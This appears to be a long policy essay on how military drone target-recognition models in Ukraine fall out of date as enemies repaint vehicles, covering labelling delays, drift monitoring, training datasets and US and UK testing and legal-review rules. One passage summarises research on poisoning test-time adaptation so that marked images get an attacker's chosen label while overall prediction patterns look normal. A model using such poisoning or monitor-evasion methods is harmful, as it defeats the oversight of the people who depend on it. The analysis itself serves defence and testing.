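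Ukraine has far more combat video than labelled training data. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that a portal opened in March 2026 with more than two million hours of combat drone footage, and that over five terabytes arrive every day. The defence ministry's main labelled collection has five million frames, equal to about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Not every frame needs a label, because consecutive frames look much alike, but a picture of a striped truck is of little use for training until someone has found and labelled it. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that cleaning and labelling data, along with training, always take the most time and money.

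When an enemy changes how its trucks look, engineers have the fewest examples of the new look at the start, when an update would help most. Suppose drones film 1,000 trucks a week, 1% of them have stripes in the first week, and the share doubles every week. Engineers who need 300 striped trucks will have them at the end of week five, when 16% of trucks have stripes. If the remaining steps take two more weeks, the update arrives at the end of week seven, when 64% of trucks have stripes and the old model finds only 58% of all trucks.

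Loading the update can also be slow. Zvook's developers can update all its stations remotely, but a small attack drone in a crate has the model it was packed with. If loading a new model takes ten minutes on each drone, a unit with 300 drones in store needs 50 hours of work. If the unit uses up its old stock without updating it, it will fly two versions at once, and the new version's test result will apply to only one of them. An update that needs a new chip takes even longer. CSIS reports that fitting one company's recognition module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month.

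### How often the model is out of date

If the enemy changes every C weeks, each change makes the last model obsolete, and retraining takes L weeks, the model is out of date for a fraction L/C of the time. According to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*, drone designs in Ukraine reportedly evolve every six weeks. Trucks may change more slowly, but six weeks can serve as an example. If the enemy changes in weeks 0, 6 and 12 and retraining takes three weeks, updates arrive in weeks 3, 9 and 15, so the model is out of date half the time. If retraining took six weeks or more, the enemy would have changed again by the time each update arrived, and the model would never be current.

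Suppose the model finds 40% of trucks when it is out of date and 90% when it is current. If it spends equal time in each state, it finds 65% on average. Shortening the delay by one week raises that average by about eight points, while improving the current model from 90% to 95% raises it by only 2.5 points. An army in this position should speed up data labelling and model loading before it tries to improve the model.

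Half is a pessimistic figure, because a new look usually spreads over several weeks and seldom makes a model useless. The share is also lower if Russia repaints only in response to losses caused by an updated model. If repainting then takes six weeks, the model is behind for three weeks of every nine, or a third of the time.

### Noticing a change without labels

Engineers can't calculate a detection rate without correct labels, which may take weeks to arrive. In the meantime, they can watch for shifts in the pattern of the model's predictions. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such shifts are an effective sign of drift.

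Falling confidence is the easiest sign to measure, but engineers can miss it if they average only the detections the model reports. Suppose the model gives green trucks a confidence of 92% and striped ones 38%, and reports only detections above 50%. If 30% of the trucks have stripes, the average over all trucks falls from 92% to 76%. The average over reported trucks stays at 92%, because the model doesn't report the striped ones. The drone therefore has to record weak detections as well as the ones it shows the pilot.

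Engineers can also look for unfamiliar inputs. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers before it chooses a label, and a computer can measure how far that list is from those of the training pictures. A rise in the share of unfamiliar pictures means that something new has appeared, and someone can review those pictures first. But the first snow of winter would also raise the share, and the method would miss changes that don't alter how things look, such as white vans starting to carry soldiers.

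Operators can supply actual labels. CSIS reports that several people can watch the same stream in Vezha, the video module of the DELTA battlefield system, and log what they see, such as tank positions and destroyed vehicles. If an operator logs a tank that the model did not flag, engineers have a recorded miss. Drones also record the pilot's control inputs, according to *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, the Japanese edition of a September 2026 MIT Technology Review article by Cory Alpert. A pilot who steers towards a truck that the model hasn't marked has more or less labelled it, though someone still has to check what the pilot was aiming at.

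Strike footage is useful because an explosion at close range often reveals what the target was. For example, a tank full of ammunition may burn, unlike a painted outline of an aircraft. The footage is also normally dated, but it shows only targets that somebody found.

### Missed targets leave no record

Suppose 100 green and 100 striped trucks use a road, and drones attack only what the model flags. The model finds 90 green trucks and 40 striped ones. In the strike footage, 31% of the trucks have stripes, although the true share is 50%. The footage shows only trucks the model found, so testing the model on it gives a detection rate of 100%. If Russia paints stripes on the green trucks too, the model will find 80 of the 200 and still score 100%. The only warning would be a drop in strikes, which lighter traffic could also cause.

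The same gap slows retraining. In the earlier example, engineers had 310 striped trucks after five weeks because they searched all the video. If they had collected only trucks that the old model flagged, they would have had 124, and would not have reached 300 until week seven.

Better evidence comes from people who search raw video without seeing the model's output. Say an operator finds 50 trucks in a sample of video, and the model finds 40 of those plus 20 that the operator missed. The model's detection rate is then about 80%, which implies 75 trucks in all. This estimate works only if the operator and the model miss trucks independently. If another 25 trucks are parked under nets that hide them from both, there are 100 trucks and the true rate is 60%. A third source, such as a thermal camera or someone on the ground, would help find the hidden trucks.

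The sample should be random, but busy analysts don't work that way. In CSIS's account, which runs to the end of 2024, Vezha's AI ranked live video by how much was happening and gave low priority to reconnaissance flights over fairly empty fields. Afterward, the team ran its detection software only on the hardest footage, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video, to save computing power. Both choices make sense for finding targets quickly, but a well-hidden vehicle is most likely to be in a field that looks empty.

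### Avengers Labs and Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine has the best-documented system for collecting such data. Volunteers began building it in 2022 and later became the Avengers team within the DELTA project. In March 2026 the defence ministry offered foreign partners a way to train models on its data, and in August it opened its platform, Avengers Labs, to Ukrainian companies. Most of the platform's five million labelled frames come from DELTA. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

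Outside developers can't download the pictures. Instead, they send training and validation code to run on the platform, according to UNITED24 Media. CSIS adds that a company can ask for footage that matches its own drone's camera, resolution and altitude.

Nobody seems to have published the age of the frames. The labelling rules cover season and metadata, so Ukraine's Ministry of Defence can probably sort its videos by date, and its *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* describes the data as continuously updated. But "updated" could mean that 1% of the frames are new or that half are. If the team had labelled frames at a steady pace since March 2022, the average frame would have been more than two years old in August 2026. About 6% would have come from the three months since the first reports of striped trucks, and most of those would show something other than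 trucks.

The team also keeps a validation set that shares no content with the training data. According to CSIS, it shows a given tank with other colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. This is close to the what-if test described earlier and is a strength of the system. It isn't necessarily a time-ordered test, though, because a 2023 picture can be absent from the training data and still be older than most of it.

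The system's best-known result has no date range either. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reported that the system analysed over 100,000 video streams a month and detected about 70% of enemy targets. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, also gives 70% and adds that the system takes 2.2 seconds to detect one piece of equipment. But according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, the ministry had already reported the 70% detection rate and the 2.2-second detection time in 2025.

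The ministry may have measured again and got 70% again. That would be impressive, because retraining would have kept up with a year of Russian changes on twice as much video as the roughly 50,000 streams in earlier reports. Or the ministry may have repeated the old figure, and the current rate could be well above or below 70%. Monthly figures would settle which is true. The ministry would also need to explain how it counted the equipment that the system missed, and how many false alarms the system raised at that rate.

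Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform, launched in January 2026 on software from the American company Palantir. It mainly serves companies that build interceptors against drones such as the Shahed. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* that they can train, test and validate models there on visual and thermal data. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use it. Its data cover different weather, times of day and sensors, which should help models handle ordinary variation. But footage from last year won't show later changes to the Shahed, however varied the conditions, and the ministry reports neither the age of the data nor any results by period.

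### British access

Britain signed an agreement on access to Avengers Labs on 24 August 2026. A month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays releasing it to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

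The length of the delay isn't public. If Ukraine held pictures back for four weeks and a British company took three weeks to retrain, the company's models would be seven weeks behind. They would never be current against an enemy that changes every six weeks. Removing identifying details could also remove the dates. The ministry could delete the place and the unit but keep the month, so that developers could train on older months and test on later ones.

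Britain may not need current models for everything it wants to do. A source told Janes (2026) that Britain is considering using the data for decision support and target identification. Target identification depends on how the enemy looks now, but the first projects do not. One, described in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at British bases. Another explores low-power chips.

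### Footage for sale and Russia's platform

Private companies also offer footage. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence launched a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war, for users in NATO and Ukraine (Zavadska, 2026, *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset*). The total doesn't show how much of the footage is recent, and no breakdown by date or results by period seem to be public. According to RBC-Ukraine, the company doesn't fully disclose where it got the footage, so a buyer may find it hard to judge whether it covers the whole front or only a few units.

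Alpert's article for MIT Technology Review describes a fast-growing market with no regulator, and argues that countries and companies should write rules for it together. It lists untraceable data and a lack of consent among the problems. Traceability also matters for testing. If two datasets contain the same flights, neither can fairly test a model trained on the other, and a buyer can't detect the overlap without being able to trace the data.

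The article also argues that the data will remain valuable long after the war. This is probably true of footage showing how drones cope with wind, smoke or lost signals, because those conditions will be much the same in ten years. But pictures of Russian trucks in 2026 will lose much of their value for target recognition once the trucks look different.

Russia announced its own service on 12 October 2026. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that the service holds video of the results of small-drone attacks and footage from larger drones, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the same number. Neither article gives the age of the footage or any detection rates. If much of the video shows attacks, the dataset will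 leave out most of the Ukrainian vehicles that Russian drones failed to find.

The service has a standard classification scheme so that all developers label the same things in the same way. This should make data from different units easier to combine, though a new kind of vehicle may have no label until the ministry adds one. The service checks that the results developers upload are complete and in the right format, but a model that misses every striped truck could still pass that check.

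Russia may also have less old footage. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press earlier in 2026 that the Russians had relied heavily on Western servers, which made it harder to save video from every drone. An army with gaps in its archive can still train on new footage, but it has fewer old images for checking whether an update has made a model worse at tasks it could already do.

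### Small models and fast retraining

Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small, specialised datasets. According to CSIS, they do this because such models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. One Ukrainian module with a camera and a small computer costs $50 to $100. According to an interview published by GZERO Media, a drone that flies once doesn't justify an expensive chip.

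CSIS also reports that smaller, specialised models were much more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive one, although it gives no scores. A National Guard developer called "Jack" gives a plausible reason in the Euromaidan Press article. Detecting a distant Shahed is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, and a thermal image at night differs from a colour image by day, so each case needs its own training and evaluation.

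A specialised model may need replacing when the fighting moves, even if no vehicle has changed. In 2022 the Avengers team trained models on video from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads, where Russian columns were passing. The models became less useful after the Russians withdrew from the north and their vehicles could no longer move freely in most areas. Drone video also brought new angles, resolutions and target sizes.

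Many small models also need many tests. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, according to the ministry. The government's Iron Range, where manufacturers try out new equipment, ran about 550 tests in its first year, or ten to eleven a week. At that pace, retesting 70 systems there after one change by the enemy would take more than six weeks. The real time would be shorter, because not all of the systems recognise vehicles and engineers can test most updates on recorded video. Still, an army should plan for the time needed to retest all its models, not just one.

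### Broad models, several sensors and synthetic pictures

The alternative to retraining is to build a model that loses less accuracy when the enemy adapts. Engineers train a larger model on more varied data, add other sensors, or create training images of changes the enemy hasn't made yet.

Which approach does better depends on the retraining delay. Suppose the enemy changes every six weeks, and a small model finds 90% of trucks when it is up to date and 40% when it is out of date. A broad model finds 85% and 70%, but takes five weeks to retrain, so it averages 72.5%. The small model averages 82% with a one-week delay and 65% with a three-week delay, and it matches the broad model at about two weeks. If real rates are close to these invented ones, an army that can't retrain the small model within about two weeks would do better with the broad model.

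There is little direct evidence that broad models work well in war. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its AI works well because it has learned from "millions" of videos, but Hipp was describing the company's own product and gave no score. The studies of AI-written text gave mixed results. Large general-purpose models performed well on new text, but a single detector trained on every version still missed much of the newest model's output.

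A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a camera finds 40% of striped trucks and a thermal sensor finds 70%, together they find 82% if their misses are independent. False alarms also add up. If each sensor wrongly flags 5% of civilian trucks, the pair wrongly flags almost 10%. CSIS notes that the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D can also show whether a vehicle was recently active, which helps to separate working trucks from wrecks.

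The way an army uses its sensors can remove this independence. Ukraine keeps many of its radars switched off until Zvook's microphones detect something, because Russia can find and attack a radar that is transmitting. If a Shahed flies too high for the microphones to pick up, the radar that could have detected it may stay off.

Of these methods, only synthetic pictures let engineers prepare for a specific change before it happens. The best public evidence is an experiment by Stein and colleagues, in which edited pictures recovered part of the accuracy lost to camouflage but may have reduced accuracy where the imitation was poor. An army could therefore edit pictures to show the changes it expects, then replace the edited pictures as real ones arrive.

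Peter Kant, who heads Enabled Intelligence, says in the RBC-Ukraine report that real footage includes unpredictable situations that no simulation can replicate. Kant sells real footage, but his point is fair, particularly for testing. A model trained on images with stripes added by an editing program will probably do well on other images edited the same way, but that score wouldn't show whether it can find a truck that a Russian crew painted by hand.

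The two approaches also overlap. Avengers Labs keeps one large, varied dataset, and developers select smaller ones from it for particular drones. An engineer could train a small model on footage from one type of camera and still include every known kind of paint, net and cage. The model may be too small to learn them all, but engineers can easily test that.

### What can go wrong in a fast update

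A retrained model may get worse at recognizing old targets, especially those that are rare in the new pictures. In the Ukrainian General Staff's loss figures for 1 to 30 November 2026, given earlier, tanks made up 0.5% of the Russian vehicles, so a random set of 1,000 vehicle pictures in that proportion would include about five tanks. Extra training can reduce accuracy even when the targets stay the same, as it did for the detector that improved on aerial views but got worse on views from the ground. The usual remedy is to mix old pictures into the new training set, but this slows training and gives less weight to the targets' new appearance.

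An update can also teach the model what the enemy wants it to learn. Suppose Russia paints stripes on a hundred wrecks along a road. Ukrainian drones film them, hurried labellers mark them as working trucks, and the next model treats stripes as strong evidence of one. Russia can then repaint its real trucks green and leave the wrecks as decoys. Labellers could prevent this by accepting only vehicles that someone has seen move, but they would then collect examples more slowly and leave out parked trucks.

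The risk is greater if nobody checks the data. In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on unlabelled pictures as they arrive, for instance by adjusting its internal numbers to make its predictions more confident. This could nearly eliminate the retraining delay, and it does help when conditions change. But Nguyen and Nguyen show that an attacker who supplies some of the pictures can steer the update. In their experiments on standard image collections, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong label to about 90% of the pictures that carried a mark chosen by the attacker. Predictions for other pictures stayed close to normal, so an engineer who watched only the overall pattern of predictions would probably not have noticed the attack.

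The attacker in these experiments had a copy of the original model and could make small, precisely calculated changes to digital pictures. Soldiers with paint and nets can't be nearly as precise, and nobody seems to have demonstrated the attack on a military drone. The experiments still give an army a good reason to protect its models. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones, which makes it harder for Russia to extract a model from a captured drone and look for weaknesses.

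Skipping tests is tempting because testing delays each update. In the example with a six-week cycle, three days of testing lower the average detection rate by about 3.6 points, because the old model stays in use three days longer. If a faulty update finds only 20% of trucks and nobody notices until the next update, the average for that cycle falls to 29%, compared with 69% for a sound update sent without testing. Assuming a test would catch every such fault in time for a fix, skipping it raises the average detection rate only if fewer than about one update in eleven is that bad. This calculation leaves out false alarms on civilian trucks, which an untested update could also greatly increase.

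Engineers can shorten the test without skipping it. Old pictures of tanks, green trucks and civilian vehicles already have labels, so a computer can score a new version on them as soon as training ends. Only the pictures of striped trucks need fresh labels, and the engineers can set some of those aside for testing before training starts. They should set aside whole flights rather than single frames, because neighbouring frames are almost the same picture.

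## When a changed enemy should trigger a new test

Even if an army can test an updated model in three days, someone still has to notice that a test is due. Military rules are fairly clear about what should happen when engineers change a weapon, but vaguer about what should happen when the weapon stays the same and the enemy changes, for example by repainting its trucks.

### How a programme fixes its enemy at a date

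In the usual American process, officials first write down what a weapon must be able to do, and intelligence analysts describe the enemy it will face. A test team then writes a master plan. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the plan covers the requirements and the reasons for them, the goals and measures for each kind of test, the resources and a schedule. The team has to finish the plan before testing starts.

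Engineers first run developmental tests to find out whether the design works and to fix what doesn't. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers then use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. Senior officials use the results to decide whether to field it. Each step depends on what the enemy was like at the time, as the example of a truck detector shows.

| Step | What fixes the enemy | Example |
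|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The list of targets | "Army trucks", with no mention of paint |
| Threat description | Intelligence available at the time of writing | Photos of green trucks |
| Test plan | The scenarios and measures that officials approve | 90% detection on 1,000 green trucks |
| Developmental tests | The pictures engineers have collected | The same green trucks |
| Operational tests | The vehicles that play the enemy | Six trucks in the range's own paint |
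| Approval | The test reports | A score of 90% |

Suppose analysts finished the threat description in January 2025, engineers had their test pictures by June 2025, and officials approved the drone in June 2026. The approval would be based on year-old pictures that show none of the striped trucks first reported in late May 2026.

Testers have good reasons to keep the enemy in a test unchanged. They can compare two rival models only if both take the same test, and a company can't build to a requirement that changes every month. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, therefore tells testers to build their independent test set on "pre-existing scenarios", such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. But it also requires the set to include examples unlike the training data and to grow over time. A team could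 follow both instructions by keeping the green trucks for comparison and adding striped ones as they appear.

### Changes in the system and changes in the enemy

It is easy to tie a new test to a change in the system, such as a new camera or a retrained model, because someone in the programme makes the change, knows its date and probably had to ask for money. A change in the enemy happens outside the programme and has no clear date, and the first sign of it may be a photo on a Russian blogger's channel. An engineer who inspects the model will find nothing wrong, because it still gives the same answer to the same picture.

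Some systems also change without anyone updating them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) studies software that pursues an assigned goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. If the software keeps information from earlier sessions, its behavior may change from one week to the next. A rule that requires a new test only after an announced update would miss this change, as well as a change in the enemy's paint.

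The main rules treat the two kinds of change quite differently.

| Rule | Change in the system | Change in the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| US senior review of autonomous weapons | Named, if the difference is substantial | Named, but only for a modified weapon |
| US monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Named | Implied by "operational environment" |
| US manual on testing AI-enabled systems | Named | Named as a changing "threat environment" |
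| Britain's JSP 936 | Named | Left to monitoring |
| US legal review | Named | Not named |

### The American rules

The main U.S. policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it by early September. The wording here is from the 2023 version, and a newer edition could differ.

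The directive requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It applies to a drone that flies into a truck after an operator has picked the truck, but not to an unarmed reconnaissance drone whose model finds the same truck for the artillery.

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action usually need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. Because this rule applies only to modified weapons, it doesn't clearly require a review when the enemy paints stripes on half its trucks and the army keeps using the old model. Retraining the model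 on striped trucks would change an algorithm, so that may require a review.

The out-of-date model can therefore keep its approval while the better one waits for approval. Officials could avoid this by approving a broader scope from the start, for example "trucks in any paint", so that retraining on a new pattern stays within that scope. The retrained model would still need a test, because the directive separately requires testers to check, after any change, that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

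Many weapons never go through the senior review. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are operator-supervised defences that protect bases and vehicles against incoming drones or missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent, but this waiver does not cover the section on testing. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes a provision on notifying Congress of such waivers.

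Under the broader monitoring requirement, the military departments must watch for changes to "the system design or operational environment" that require more testing. Repainted enemy vehicles are presumably part of the operational environment, though the directive doesn't define the term. However, the stated purpose is to make sure that the weapon keeps avoiding unintended engagements and resisting interference. A model that misses 60% of striped trucks but flags no more civilian trucks than before would still meet both goals, so the requirement protects bystanders better than it preserves the weapon's usefulness.

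A broader clause requires officials to check, before they field a weapon that needs senior review, that someone will monitor changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could lead to failures. The directive's definition of failure includes a loss of function caused by jamming, decoys or other countermeasures, which clearly covers striped paint. Testers must also confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The directive doesn't define "rapidly", and even three weeks, which is fast for a Pentagon programme, would be too slow against an enemy that changes that often.

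The manual on AI-enabled systems comes closest to naming a changed enemy as a trigger. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The test strategy must list the measures that testers must re-evaluate because of the "rapidly changing threat environment". Testers must also "enable timely detection of data drift". The manual also covers unarmed systems, such as the reconnaissance drone.

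But the manual sets no thresholds. The programme manager chooses the criteria and is usually also responsible for cost and schedule, which gives the manager a reason to choose criteria that seldom trigger a test. The manual also calls for testing to keep pace with the model's "development cadence". If developers release two versions a year, testers could meet that standard with two tests, even if the enemy changed eight times in that year.

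### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" and for assuring Parliament and the public that the armed forces are doing so safely. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the directive requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to continue assurance whenever someone modifies a model.

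The right interval between checks could be a week or a year. If a team checks every 13 weeks and the enemy changes every six, about two changes will pass between checks. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, partly because adversaries adapt. It also finds that the British rules have not yet become concrete contract terms. A company with a contract for one finished model has little reason to pay for a new test when Russian soldiers adapt, for example by using paint. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a defence ministry handbook for suppliers describes assurance as a cycle with ongoing monitoring. That is sound advice, but suppliers also need to know how often to test and who pays.

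### Critical intelligence parameters

American programmes have an older tool for this, the critical intelligence parameter. It is an enemy capability, or a threshold for one, that would seriously reduce a weapon's effectiveness or its chance of surviving. For a stealthy aircraft, it might be an enemy radar that can detect the aircraft from more than a certain distance. The programme names its parameters in advance, and intelligence agencies watch for them. If the enemy crosses a threshold, officials review the programme. The Pentagon described this practice in the manual for its joint requirements process, but it ordered that process abolished in August 2025, so newer programmes may handle it differently.

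The idea also applies beyond missiles and radars. It suits radio signals particularly well, because a receiver can check a condition such as "search radars transmit above 9,450 MHz". For paint or cages, the parameter could be the share of vehicles that have them. In the earlier example, the army could accept the drop in detection until 20% of the trucks had stripes. If that share grows by five percentage points a week and an update takes three weeks, the threshold has to be 5% for the update to arrive in time.

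It is hard to detect when a threshold that low has been crossed. Suppose analysts look at 100 trucks each week and report a breach if at least five have stripes. If 5% of all trucks have stripes, the analysts will report a breach only 56% of the time. At 10%, they will report one about 98% of the time, but by then a week has gone by. Looking at more trucks would help, as would starting to collect pictures for retraining as soon as the first striped truck appears.

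Somebody also has to think of the change beforehand, which is harder. In 2025 a programme could have named "paint that breaks up the outline", but few would have listed zebra stripes. A broader parameter would be any modification that appears on 5% of trucks and is missing from the test set. It would cover stripes, logs, cages and later modifications. It would also be triggered by harmless changes such as new number plates, so the first step should be a quick test on a few dozen pictures rather than a full review.

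Some new tactics can also be measured, such as the share of soldiers on motorcycles or the hour at which attacks begin. Soldiers travelling in white civilian vans can't be counted unless someone sees them get in or out. An agency that normally follows the development of new missiles over years may not be set up to count painted trucks every week. Drone units that already watch the roads are better placed to do it.

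### Proposals for continuing tests

In 2021 Brown and colleagues told evaluators to adjust the test set if their understanding of the threat changes, and to tell operators under which conditions they had tested a model. In a 2023 study of AI testing in the Air Force, the US National Academies found no standard, repeatable process. It urged testing throughout a system's life and recommended putting one senior leader in charge of the problem.

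In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues call "periodic or event-driven revalidation" essential. They work at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that advise it. In their framework, developers state a claim about the system, collect evidence for it and plan how to keep the claim supported after fielding. They expect clear requirements to speed up fielding because developers would know from the start what evidence they need.

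The main claim is that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". If the developers define that scope as "Russian army trucks", stripes painted on the trucks can make the claim false, and someone has to act. If they add "in standard paint", the claim stays true but covers a shrinking share of the trucks on the road. This narrower scope describes the test more accurately, but it helps a drone crew only if someone tracks how many trucks still fall within it.

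Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions that agentic systems weaken, including the assumption that evidence stays current. They distinguish between a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Their paper concerns command systems and leaves out conventional recognition models, but the distinction also fits the truck detector. The claim is that the model finds 90% of enemy trucks, the evidence is a test on 1,000 green ones, and the argument is that enemy trucks look like those in the test. When the enemy paints stripes on its trucks, the evidence is still valid for green trucks, but the argument no longer holds because enemy trucks now look different from those tested.

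They conclude that the decision to field a system should become "a continuing act". Some evidence can come only from use. Where testers can't get evidence, the remaining uncertainty should have expiry conditions and a named owner. They also admit that even narrow claims about agentic systems depend on methods that are not yet mature. A truck detector is easier to test because a tester can score it picture by picture.

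### The Pentagon's test office

Much of the American system depends on DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. Under Directive 3000.09, it sets standards for collecting data after fielding and directs further tests when a weapon changes. It also approves the operational test plans of major programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size.

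The cut leaves fewer independent people to point out when a test plan describes the enemy as it was two years ago. It doesn't halve the number of tests, because the armed services have their own test agencies. DOT&E still produced its 2025 review, which includes the findings on F-35 software described earlier. That review is evidence that the office can follow a large programme year by year, but not that it could oversee retests of dozens of recognition models every few weeks. For models that change that often, the services would have to do most of the retesting, and DOT&E could check a sample.

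### Legal review and old performance data

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states to review new weapons and determine whether their use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Britain, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon plans to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no outside body approves the result.

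The legal review of a rifle depends on properties that stay the same whoever the enemy is. A lawyer reviewing a recognition model needs to know how well it distinguishes military targets from civilian ones, which depends on who is using the road. When the enemy in an earlier example moved most of its supplies to rail, the share of correct flags fell from about 95% to less than half. A lawyer who had approved the weapon because of the 95% figure would have approved something quite different from what was now in use.

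The approval does not obviously lapse when the enemy changes. Article 36 concerns new weapons and sets no expiry date for a review. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2006 recommends another review when a state modifies a weapon, but that is a change in the system, not in the enemy. One could argue that a model whose flags are mostly wrong is in effect a new weapon. The opposing argument is that Article 57 of the same treaty already covers this problem, because it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. On that view, the review establishes that a weapon can be used lawfully, and the commander decides whether using it is lawful under current conditions.

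The second reading fits the text better, but it works only if the commander has current figures. A commander who has only an 18-month-old score of 95% can't judge the risk to civilians. To address this, lawyers could write the performance they relied on into the approval, for instance "no more than one wrong flag in ten on roads with civilian traffic". Testers would then know when to send the weapon back to the lawyers.

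In the United States, the decision would stay within the military. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June 2026 order places accountability for AI use in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Directive 3000.09 already requires commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their "design, testing, certification" and approval. A commander who knows that half the trucks have stripes, and that none did in the test, has good reason to doubt that ordinary use still meets that standard.

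### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's leadership wants faster approvals, above all for weapons against drones. In October 2026 a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A memo the next month aimed to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The case for speed is strong if the enemy changes every few weeks. If a weapon waits a year for approval, soldiers go without its protection for that year, and the information about the enemy behind it is a year old when it arrives.

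A rushed change can also kill the wrong people. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could put American troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force.

Friendly fire is a realistic risk with recognition models. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and both cover them in nets and spikes. If engineers retrain a model in a hurry on pictures of Russian tanks with a new kind of cage, it may learn to treat any caged tank as Russian. A test with no Ukrainian tanks would not reveal this.

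The two sides are partly talking about different delays. The November memo is about approvals, while Gallego's letter is largely about tests. An army can speed up approvals without testing any less. In the three-week update described earlier, testing took three days, and collecting and labelling pictures took 11. Halving the testing time would save a day and a half, too little to justify the added risk. Live trials of a new warhead or engine take much longer, but retraining on new pictures changes neither, so it shouldn't require repeating those trials.

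Keeping the approved version is not always safer, either. If the enemy's change mainly makes the old model miss trucks, keeping that model means the army loses targets but civilians are spared. If the enemy's trucks have left the road and civilians remain, most of the vehicles the old model flags are civilian, and an update might protect civilians better. A rule that treats updates as risky and old models as safe gets the second case wrong.

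### Expiry conditions, fixed checks and limits on use

A test report should give the date of the test, the dates of its oldest and newest pictures, and the modifications those pictures include. A drone crew that sees a swirling pattern can then at least tell that nobody has tested the model on it. Expiry conditions go further by stating in advance what will make the report invalid. The thresholds below are invented.

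| Condition | Who watches for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The newest test picture is eight weeks old | Test officer | Repeat the test on recent pictures |
| 5% of trucks carry a modification missing from the test | Intelligence analysts | Test that modification |
| Operators reject one flag in ten on mixed roads | Drone unit | Check false alarms on civilian vehicles |
| The share of unfamiliar images doubles | Engineers | Look at those images within two days |

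A calendar date alone is a crude condition. If changes come at random, once every six weeks on average, a report that expires after four weeks will expire about half the time before anything has changed. When a change does come within the four weeks, the model will fly for about two more weeks on average before the report expires. For known kinds of change, the other three conditions are better, but the date is still worth having because it is the only condition that doesn't depend on somebody noticing something.

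A small fixed check on old labelled pictures before each update is the easiest compromise to defend, because it takes almost no time. The number of pictures limits how small a change the check can detect. If a model wrongly flags 2% of civilian cars, it will flag about one in a set of 50. A faulty update that wrongly flags 25% will flag 12 or 13, an obvious change. A rise from 2% to 4% would add only one car, and testers would need several hundred cars to detect it reliably. The set should also include the army's own vehicles.

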